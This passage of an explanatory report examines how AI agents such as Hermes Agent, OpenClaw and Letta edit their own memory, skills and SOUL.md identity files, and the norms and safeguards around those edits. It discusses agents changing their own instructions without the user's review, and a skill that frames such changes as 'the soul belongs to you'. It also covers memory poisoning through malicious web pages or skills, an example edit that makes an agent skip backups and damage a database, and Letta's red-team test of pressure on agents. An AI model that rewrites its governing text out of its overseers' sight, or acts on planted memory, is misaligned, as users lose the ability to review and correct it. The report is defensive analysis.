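| Premise | Have the maintainers stated it? |
|---|---|
| Unprompted saving is the point of the feature | Yes, when describing the product, but not as a reason for this default |
| People tire of approving edits | No, though they give frequent false alarms as the reason for turning off the skill scanner |
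| Users can undo bad edits | They describe ways to undo edits, but don't give this as a reason for the default |

#### Unprompted saving is the point

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* presents learning through saved skills as one of the agent's distinguishing features. The memory documentation says the agent saves useful facts without being asked. Hermes Agent's *Development Guide* says a security fix is wrong if it "kills the feature's purpose." The guide doesn't apply this rule to `write_approval`, but a maintainer could easily use it to oppose turning the gate on for everyone.

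A gate wouldn't stop the agent from learning, though. The agent would still notice that a deployment needs a certain setting and propose a skill, and the user would only have to accept it. For users who give the background review extra tools, Nous Research similarly recommends tools that propose a change for a person to review over tools that make the change directly.

The premise is more convincing if users don't check the approval queue. When an agent forgets something it was told to remember, Nous Research's troubleshooting guide advises checking whether the entry is still waiting for approval. A user with the gate on might send "Prefer short answers" through Telegram and assume that was enough, but the preference won't reach later sessions until they approve the entry. So a gate meant to catch unwanted edits can also block ones the user explicitly asked for.

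The runtime could reduce this burden by letting the user require approval only for edits from the background review. It already records whether an edit came from the review or from the user's turn. But the agent also saves things unprompted during conversations, so some wrong assumptions would still be saved without approval.

#### People tire of approving

How tiring an approval gate is depends on what people have to read. Someone whose agent takes 50 turns a day would get about five background reviews, and some of those would save nothing. Reading a few 200-character memory entries shouldn't take more than a minute. Reading several skill edits properly could take much longer, so fatigue is a better reason to leave the skill gate off by default than to leave the memory gate off.

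Hermes Agent's treatment of terminal commands offers some indirect support. In Gormes, a third-party copy of the documentation from April 2026, a person had to approve every flagged command by default. The current default is a "smart" mode in which a model approves low-risk commands, denies dangerous ones and refers only uncertain cases to the user. This should mean fewer interruptions, although Nous Research may have changed the default for another reason. Agents also run commands far more often than they edit memory, so people who are tired of approving commands might not mind approving a few memory entries.

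Some tired users will ignore the queue, which keeps bad edits out but also stops the agent from learning. Others will clear it with `/memory approve all`, which accepts every edit at once. The gate then gives almost no protection, and these users may be less watchful than before because they believe they are reviewing the edits. Nous Research hasn't published figures on how often users reject edits, which would help to show which response is more common.

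People who would approve everything anyway are probably better off with `verbose` notices than with the gate. The notices show a preview of each background edit in the chat, and the user has to act only if something looks wrong. People who mainly object to the background review can turn off its automatic runs and start one by hand with `/refine`.

#### Users can undo bad edits

The change ledger makes this partly true for skills. Memory has less protection. A user can correct or delete an entry, but Nous Research doesn't describe a memory ledger that would restore the earlier wording. The rule that holds background changes and removals partly makes up for this.

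Hermes Agent also has checkpoints, which are project snapshots that the user can restore. They don't seem to cover changes to memory, because the runtime takes one before it uses the general file tools or a destructive terminal command, and the memory tool isn't among the listed triggers. Checkpoints are also off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and Rollback* explains that they take up storage and that "most users never use `/rollback`." If people rarely undo changes to their projects, they probably won't often undo changes to an agent's memory, which they look at less.

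The larger problem is that an agent can act on a bad edit before anyone reads it. Suppose the background review adds a line to the website skill telling the agent to skip the backup because it takes too long. That night a scheduled job follows the skill, deploys a faulty update without a backup and damages the site's database. In the morning the user finds the notice and reverses the edit, which restores the skill but doesn't repair the database.

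Hermes Agent's other safeguards might not prevent this. Its check for dangerous terminal commands may not flag an ordinary deployment command, and because it examines commands individually, it can't detect that the agent never made a backup. The runtime skips this check if the agent runs its commands in a container, because the container is supposed to protect the user's machine, but the container can't protect a website that the agent is allowed to change.

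How much time the user has to catch a mistake depends on the runtime and the kind of text. Mem0's *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent Memory Comparison* (2026) notes that OpenClaw reloads memory on every turn, so a false entry can affect the next reply. Hermes Agent uses a snapshot of memory, which normally gives the user until the next session to correct the entry. That delay doesn't apply to skills, because the agent reads a skill's full text when it opens the skill.

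Being able to undo edits is a reasonable defence of leaving approval off by default when mistakes do little harm. If the agent wrongly saves "User prefers French," the user gets one reply in the wrong language and can delete the entry. It's a much weaker defence for a skill that deploys a website or sends payments, particularly if a scheduled job uses it while nobody is watching. But Hermes Agent's skill gate applies to all skills or none, so a user who wants to approve changes to the payments skill also has to approve every correction to the one that formats recipes.

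## How community norms formed around agent self-editing

Hermes Agent ships with its approval gates off, and OpenClaw only instructs the agent to mention changes to SOUL.md, so how closely people watch an agent's edits depends a lot on habit. Since late 2025, developers, users and security reviewers have recommended several habits. Some have become norms, meaning practices that people follow, or expect of others, without the software forcing them.

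Version control illustrates the difference between a norm, a default and an enforced rule. OpenClaw advises owners to keep the agent's files in a private git repository, which is a norm because owners can ignore it. OpenClaw also creates a repository for each new workspace if git is installed, which is a default. Letta Code now requires agents to use git-backed memory, which is an enforced rule.

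The three runtimes support four norms to different degrees:

| Norm | Letta | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's text under version control | Required in Letta Code | A ledger of skill edits, but not git | A repository by default; commits are optional |
| Have the agent report changes to its identity file | No rule, though the git log shows changes | No rule for SOUL.md | A request in the SOUL.md template |
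| Record who wrote what | A separate git identity for each agent | A marker on skills that the background review creates | A source check when the runtime promotes notes to long-term memory |
| Review identity edits as policy changes | No review, but developers can lock the persona, at least in the older layout | No gate for SOUL.md | No gate for SOUL.md |

### Keeping the agent's text under version control

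The earliest clear statement of this norm seems to be in documentation that OpenClaw published on 7 January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot. It advised owners to put the workspace in a private git repository "so it is backed up and recoverable." Owners had to create the repository by hand. The same page explained how to use it to move an agent to a new computer.

OpenClaw first recommended git as a backup. Letta, which announced its move to git-based memory on 12 February, also had mainly practical reasons. Users and security reviewers later began recommending the git history as a way to check what an agent had done to itself, and this became a more prominent reason for using git.

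Users helped spread the practice. Implexa's *OpenClaw Checkpoint*, a listing on a website for agent skills, describes a skill that backs up the workspace to git, including scheduled jobs and the agent's instructions, but leaves out passwords and API keys. Selvanathan's *How I Back Up an OpenClaw Assistant Without Leaking Private State* describes a more selective script, which copies files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md into a backup folder but leaves out CVs, screenshots and private imports. This gives Selvanathan a history of the text that governs each agent without uploading everything the agent has handled.

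OpenClaw's AGENTS.md template lists "commit and push your own changes" among the things an agent may do without asking. This makes commits more likely, but it also lets the agent choose when to record its own edits. If it changes SOUL.md twice before committing, the history shows only the second version.

GitHub's *Repo Memory* describes a feature that leaves less to the agent. The software stores automated agents' memory in git, signs the commits and limits the size of each change. If two runs save changes at about the same time, it reapplies the later run's edits on top of the newest version, and those edits replace any text they conflict with ("your changes win"). The overwritten text should still be in the git history, but somebody has to look for it.

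### Reporting changes to the identity file

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, set the condition that an agent should tell its user when it edits SOUL.md. In a February 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), he said the agent could modify the file "with the one condition that I wanna know."

*Your Agent Has a Soul File. It's Empty*, a blog post by The Agentsmiths, a company that designs agent personas, dates Steinberger's first public SOUL.md repository to 2 December 2025 and the OpenClaw template to 20 December. It's unclear whether the template included the request from the start, but OpenClaw's line history suggests it was already there when developers reformatted the file on 31 January.

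An agent may have written the sentence. Steinberger found the first templates dry, so he asked his own agent to rewrite them and "infuse" them with its personality. "I didn't write any of those words," he told Fridman, though he said the original intent was his.

Steinberger added that he would know about changes anyway, because he sees the agent's tool calls. Someone who talks to an agent through WhatsApp probably doesn't see them, so the agent's message may be the only notice they get. In the matplotlib case, the agent's SOUL.md included the request to report changes, but the operator still couldn't say when some of the lines had appeared.

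The request spread largely by copying. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, a community guide, repeats it almost word for word in a sample file. Implexa also lists a skill that teaches agents to revise SOUL.md over time and to present a change to the user as "I've grown," not "I've updated your settings." According to the skill's instructions, the human has oversight, "but the soul belongs to you." An agent that follows these instructions will still tell the user about a change, but the user might not realise that they can object.

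None of the three runtimes enforces the request, although doing so wouldn't be hard. A runtime could compare SOUL.md with its contents at the end of the last session and show the user any difference, even if the model didn't mention the edit.

### Recording who wrote what

Two groups arrived at this norm for different reasons. Security specialists wanted to know whether text came from an untrusted source. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks for AI agents, on 10 December 2025. One entry covers memory poisoning, and *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, includes "provenance tracking" among the remedies.

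Nous Research introduced its provenance marker to keep the Curator from archiving users' own skills. The marker doesn't protect against poisoning, because if the background review writes a skill after reading a malicious web page, that skill gets the same marker as any other skill it writes.

In the Hermes Agent development guide, Nous Research's maintainers ask anyone who reuses a contributor's code to keep the original author in the git history, but there is no similar record of authorship for lines in SOUL.md.

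Text can also lose its history when a user changes runtimes. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration* describes a script that puts imported skills in an `openclaw-imports` folder, so the user can tell where they came from. The script also converts MEMORY.md and USER.md into Hermes Agent memory entries. Unless the user keeps the old files, it may be hard to tell later which runtime's agent first saved an entry.

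An agent's statements about itself are no substitute for such a record. In the interview, Steinberger read aloud a passage from his agent's soul file, which includes "I wrote this, but I won't remember writing it." That sentence would stay the same if a person rewrote everything around it or copied it into another agent's file. Steinberger also seemed unsure whether an agent can trust its own memory files. He said it "can't even trust them in a way," then added that maybe it can.

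### Treating identity edits as policy changes

On 13 May 2026, ClawHub published its security review of Agent Soul System, a skill for managing SOUL.md files. ClawHub recommended treating changes to SOUL.md "like changes to agent policy," with versioned backups, a view of the changes, and the user's approval. This is the earliest clear statement of the norm that has a firm date.

ClawHub's main concern was a web editor that came with the skill. The editor ran a small server on the user's computer and accepted changes to SOUL.md without a password, so a malicious web page could have rewritten the agent's personality. According to the skill's documentation, the server also started in the background whenever the user logged in to Windows. ClawHub was worried mostly about outsiders changing the file, but its reasoning also applies to an agent's own edits, because in both cases later sessions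 follow text that the user hasn't seen.

ClawHub's review, which gave the skill a "Warn" rating, is only advice, and its scanner examined the files without running them. Reviews like this can still spread a norm because people read them when deciding whether to install a skill.

OpenClaw's own guidance has a different emphasis, describing SOUL.md as the place for the agent's voice and warning owners not to turn it into "a security policy dump." An owner can follow this advice by keeping formal rules in AGENTS.md and still want to approve changes to SOUL.md, since a line about never backing down can affect what an agent does as much as a formal rule. But an owner who thinks the file only sets the agent's tone is less likely to review it.

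This is probably the weakest of the four norms. Security researchers have made similar recommendations for AGENTS.md, but there's little sign that ordinary users review changes to either file.

### Rules for contributors

Maintainers also shape these norms by deciding which code changes to accept. Hermes Agent's development guide, in a copy from May 2026 or later, lists contributions that the project rejects "even when well-built," including "'Fixes' that destroy the feature they secure." Before restricting what the agent can do, contributors should search the git history for the original developer's intent and look for a fix that preserves the feature.

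The guide also warns against mistaking a deliberate choice for an oversight. In one example, the maintainers rejected a change that would have made Hermes Agent's profiles inherit settings from the default profile, because they had kept profiles separate on purpose. A proposal to stop the agent from editing SOUL.md would raise the same question of whether the current behavior is deliberate. The case for it would be fairly good because, according to Nous Research's documentation, the user writes that file. Requiring approval for every skill edit would be harder to justify, since unprompted learning is central to the product.

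Gradual problems don't fit these rules well. A contributor proposing a fix should reproduce the problem in the current code and identify the exact line where it occurs. That's reasonable for a crash, but if an agent gets worse over 50 small edits to its skills, there may be no such line. The project lets an automated reviewer close a contribution if it cannot reproduce the problem, though only a human maintainer may reject a contribution as unwanted.

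OpenClaw's security policy treats memory files as trusted, which makes it similarly hard to report poisoning. Maintainers who receive many reports need rules like these, but the rules leave people with no obvious way to raise concerns about slow drift or poisoned notes.

### Users' cautious setups

Users have filed issues, including one that apparently led OpenClaw to remove its soul-evil hook, and have published their own precautions. In *I Keep Hermes Agent's Self-Improvement OFF For the First 14 Days*, Karanjkar reports that eleven skills an agent wrote had made its work worse in three business workflows within two weeks. Karanjkar spent an evening checking every skill and restoring an earlier state.

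Karanjkar now spends the first three days of a new deployment watching how the agent handles real tasks, then about a week writing skills by hand. Karanjkar then sets up git so that each skill the agent writes will produce a commit, and only after that lets the agent create skills, up to two a day.

One reason is that the model that wrote a skill also judges whether it's any good. Another is that new users spend their first days experimenting, so the agent may save procedures that the user is about to abandon. Waiting two weeks could help with the second problem but wouldn't help with the first.

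The post is one person's account, with no measurements, and it promotes the writer's business. Some of its advice may not work. Its settings, such as `auto_create`, don't match the ones Nous Research documents for controlling skill edits, so anyone who copies them should check that they have an effect. Karanjkar also relies on pinning to keep the agent from changing important skills, but Nous Research had dropped that protection by 19 May, so the agent could still rewrite a pinned deployment skill.

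Other users want more self-editing. In the Letta forum thread *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, the participant who found sleep-time agents lazy shared a persona with the instruction to be "extremely aggressive with memory management."

### Letta's constitution for its agents

Letta wrote its norms for the agents themselves. Its *Context Constitution*, published on 2 April 2026, opens by describing itself as a document "written by humans for you, the Letta agent." According to its announcement, Letta bases its prompts on the document and uses it to train models. The document can therefore influence an agent more directly than advice written for users, who may never read it.

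Letta advises agents to reprogram their own prompts as they learn, but in small, deliberate steps. Since agents usually have no score to show whether an edit helped, they should watch its effects and adjust. They should also remove stale text without erasing their identity. In Letta's example, an agent that has become very blunt through many small changes could lose that trait if it tidied its prompt too thoroughly.

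Letta also considers what an agent should do if a user's request conflicts with its persona. The agent should ask itself whether its circumstances have changed, whether acting out of character would damage the user's trust, and whether it misunderstood the user. It can then keep or revise its identity.

These instructions give the agent a lot of discretion. Letta wants agents to aim for long-term helpfulness to their users, but it also describes its mission as creating AI that learns "entirely unconstrained by human intervention," and calls agents "the owners of their own context." Unlike OpenClaw's template, the constitution doesn't ask an agent to tell the user when it changes its identity. The user would have to check Letta's git history to see the change.

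The Commonplace project's review, *Context Constitution*, notes that the document it covers is prose with no code to implement it. The document's repository has no mechanism for reviewing an edit before it takes effect, or for resolving a conflict between a user's instructions and an identity the agent wrote for itself. The review concludes that the language of identity brings "both power and risk."

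Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026) tested whether models follow that constitution. Letta divided it into 17 principles, such as identifying with one's past and treating one's memory as one's own work. It gave each model a set of memories and past messages, then had another model play a user who tried, over up to 20 turns, to make it abandon one of the principles. Each model went through six conversations per principle.

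Claude Opus 4.7 did best. Letta's prompt improved every model's results, but even the strongest models eventually gave way under pressure. Nearly all of them described themselves as temporary processes. Letta considers this a serious fault, because an agent that expects to vanish after one reply has no reason to maintain its memory.

The test can also penalise an accurate answer. Under pressure, an agent running on Opus 4.7 agreed that its memories "were NOT written by past-me through lived conversation." Letta counted this as a failure, even though the memories were supplied for the test. A model that learned to pass could become too willing to accept everything in its memory as its own, including a line an attacker had planted. That would work against the effort to record who wrote what.

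Some resistance to pressure is useful, though, because an agent that gives up its notes easily would also be easy for an attacker to manipulate. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that the model's general knowledge was more reliable than its records of their past work. Opus refused to discard the records, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed to stop using them.

### What the standards require

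OWASP lists memory poisoning as ASI06. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers an agent's memory, its context window and the document collections it searches. Aikido, in its summary, recommends keeping memories separate, filtering text before the agent saves it, and letting suspicious entries expire.

*OWASP ASI06*, from another security company, PointGuard AI, also recommends human review for "high-risk recalls." The software would prompt the user when the agent is about to act on a memory, whereas Hermes Agent's gate does so when the agent saves one. Users would have fewer entries to read and could see what each one would affect. But the software would have to recognise which recalls are risky.

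OWASP's list is guidance that developers are free to ignore, and it doesn't prohibit self-editing. A separate OWASP guide treats memory and reflection as normal components of an agent. The list's ASI06 entry is mainly about attackers. Both security companies mention gradual drift, but they attribute it to hostile or tainted content. The entry mostly doesn't cover an agent that spoils its own notes by rewriting them too often.

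*Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)* describes Agent Memory Guard, OWASP software that developers can add to an agent. It checks each read and write and can block, redact or quarantine suspicious text. It can also flag changes to protected entries, and it keeps snapshots so an operator can restore an earlier state. A developer could presumably use it to protect an agent's identity text if all edits go through the guard, but an agent that edits SOUL.md with a general file tool might bypass it.

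The Agent Skills format, which all three runtimes use, provides even less guidance on self-editing. Anthropic released it as an open standard in December 2025 and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Li, Wu et al., 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). The header of a SKILL.md file must contain a name and a description, but it doesn't have to identify the author or state who may edit the file.

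Each runtime has had to invent its own rules. Hermes Agent uses a separate usage file to record which skills the Curator may manage, so copying a skill to another runtime probably won't copy that information.

The researchers also criticise how users approve skills. A user typically approves a skill once, and the skill then keeps its permissions indefinitely. If the agent later rewrites the skill, the earlier approval could cover instructions the user has never read. The format also lets each runtime decide whether to sandbox a skill's scripts. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT plugins had to pass a review before publication, but the researchers say the major skill marketplaces don't require one.

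### Product or liability?

The companies behind these runtimes present self-editing as a reason to use them. On its website, Letta advertises agents that "self-improve" without new models and keep all their context in git. Yang (2026) introduces *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*, an interview with Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, by describing how Hermes Agent builds and cleans up its own skills and gets better with use.

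Steinberger's reasons are more personal. He said that his agent's account of waking up without memories gave him goosebumps, and that he found it "more profound than I should find it." He also compared working with coding agents to managing engineers. Managers have to accept that their engineers won't write code exactly as they would themselves, and can fix it later if it causes trouble. When an agent makes a coding mistake, Steinberger usually asks it to fix the problem rather than restoring the old version. The same attitude would make an editable SOUL.md seem fairly safe, because mistakes look easy to correct.

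Security companies see the same freedom as a security weakness. Palo Alto Networks argues that OpenClaw has no "enforceable trust boundaries" between untrusted content and the reasoning that controls powerful tools. It warns that instructions hidden in a downloaded skill can enter the agent's memory without any filtering or human check. In this view, a self-edit is an unapproved change to the agent's instructions, and even a well-meaning agent can be tricked into making a harmful one.

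The two sides tend to have different users in mind. Steinberger was describing an agent whose tool calls he watches, while Palo Alto Networks is thinking partly of companies with passwords and business data to protect. Karanjkar suggests using a trial environment and a rollback procedure for changes to an agent's skills if you would use them for changes to a program's code. Otherwise, the default settings are probably fine. This test is more useful than a general verdict on self-editing because it considers how much harm a bad edit could do. It works less well for identity files, because a change to SOUL.md affects both important and trivial tasks.

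### How many people follow these norms?

Documentation and forum posts show what people recommend, but not how many people follow the advice. The Agentsmiths comes closest to measuring what people do. It reports 5,637 code repositories that referred to SOUL.md in March 2026. It also classifies 78% of a sample of 72 published personas as job descriptions with little personality.

The company's broader claims are less reliable. It says that five million developers adopted the format within four months, and elsewhere that 319,000 did. The smaller number is OpenClaw's count of GitHub stars, which people can give to a project without installing it. Neither the stars nor the personas show whether agents edit their own files or whether anyone reviews the changes.

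Better figures would be hard to collect, partly because of the projects' privacy practices. OpenClaw advises owners to keep their repositories private, so a study of public ones would miss most of the people who follow the advice. Nous Research won't accept new usage tracking in Hermes Agent until users can opt in, so it probably doesn't know how many have turned on `write_approval`. Researchers could ask volunteers to run a script that counts the commits to SOUL.md and lists who made them, without revealing its contents.
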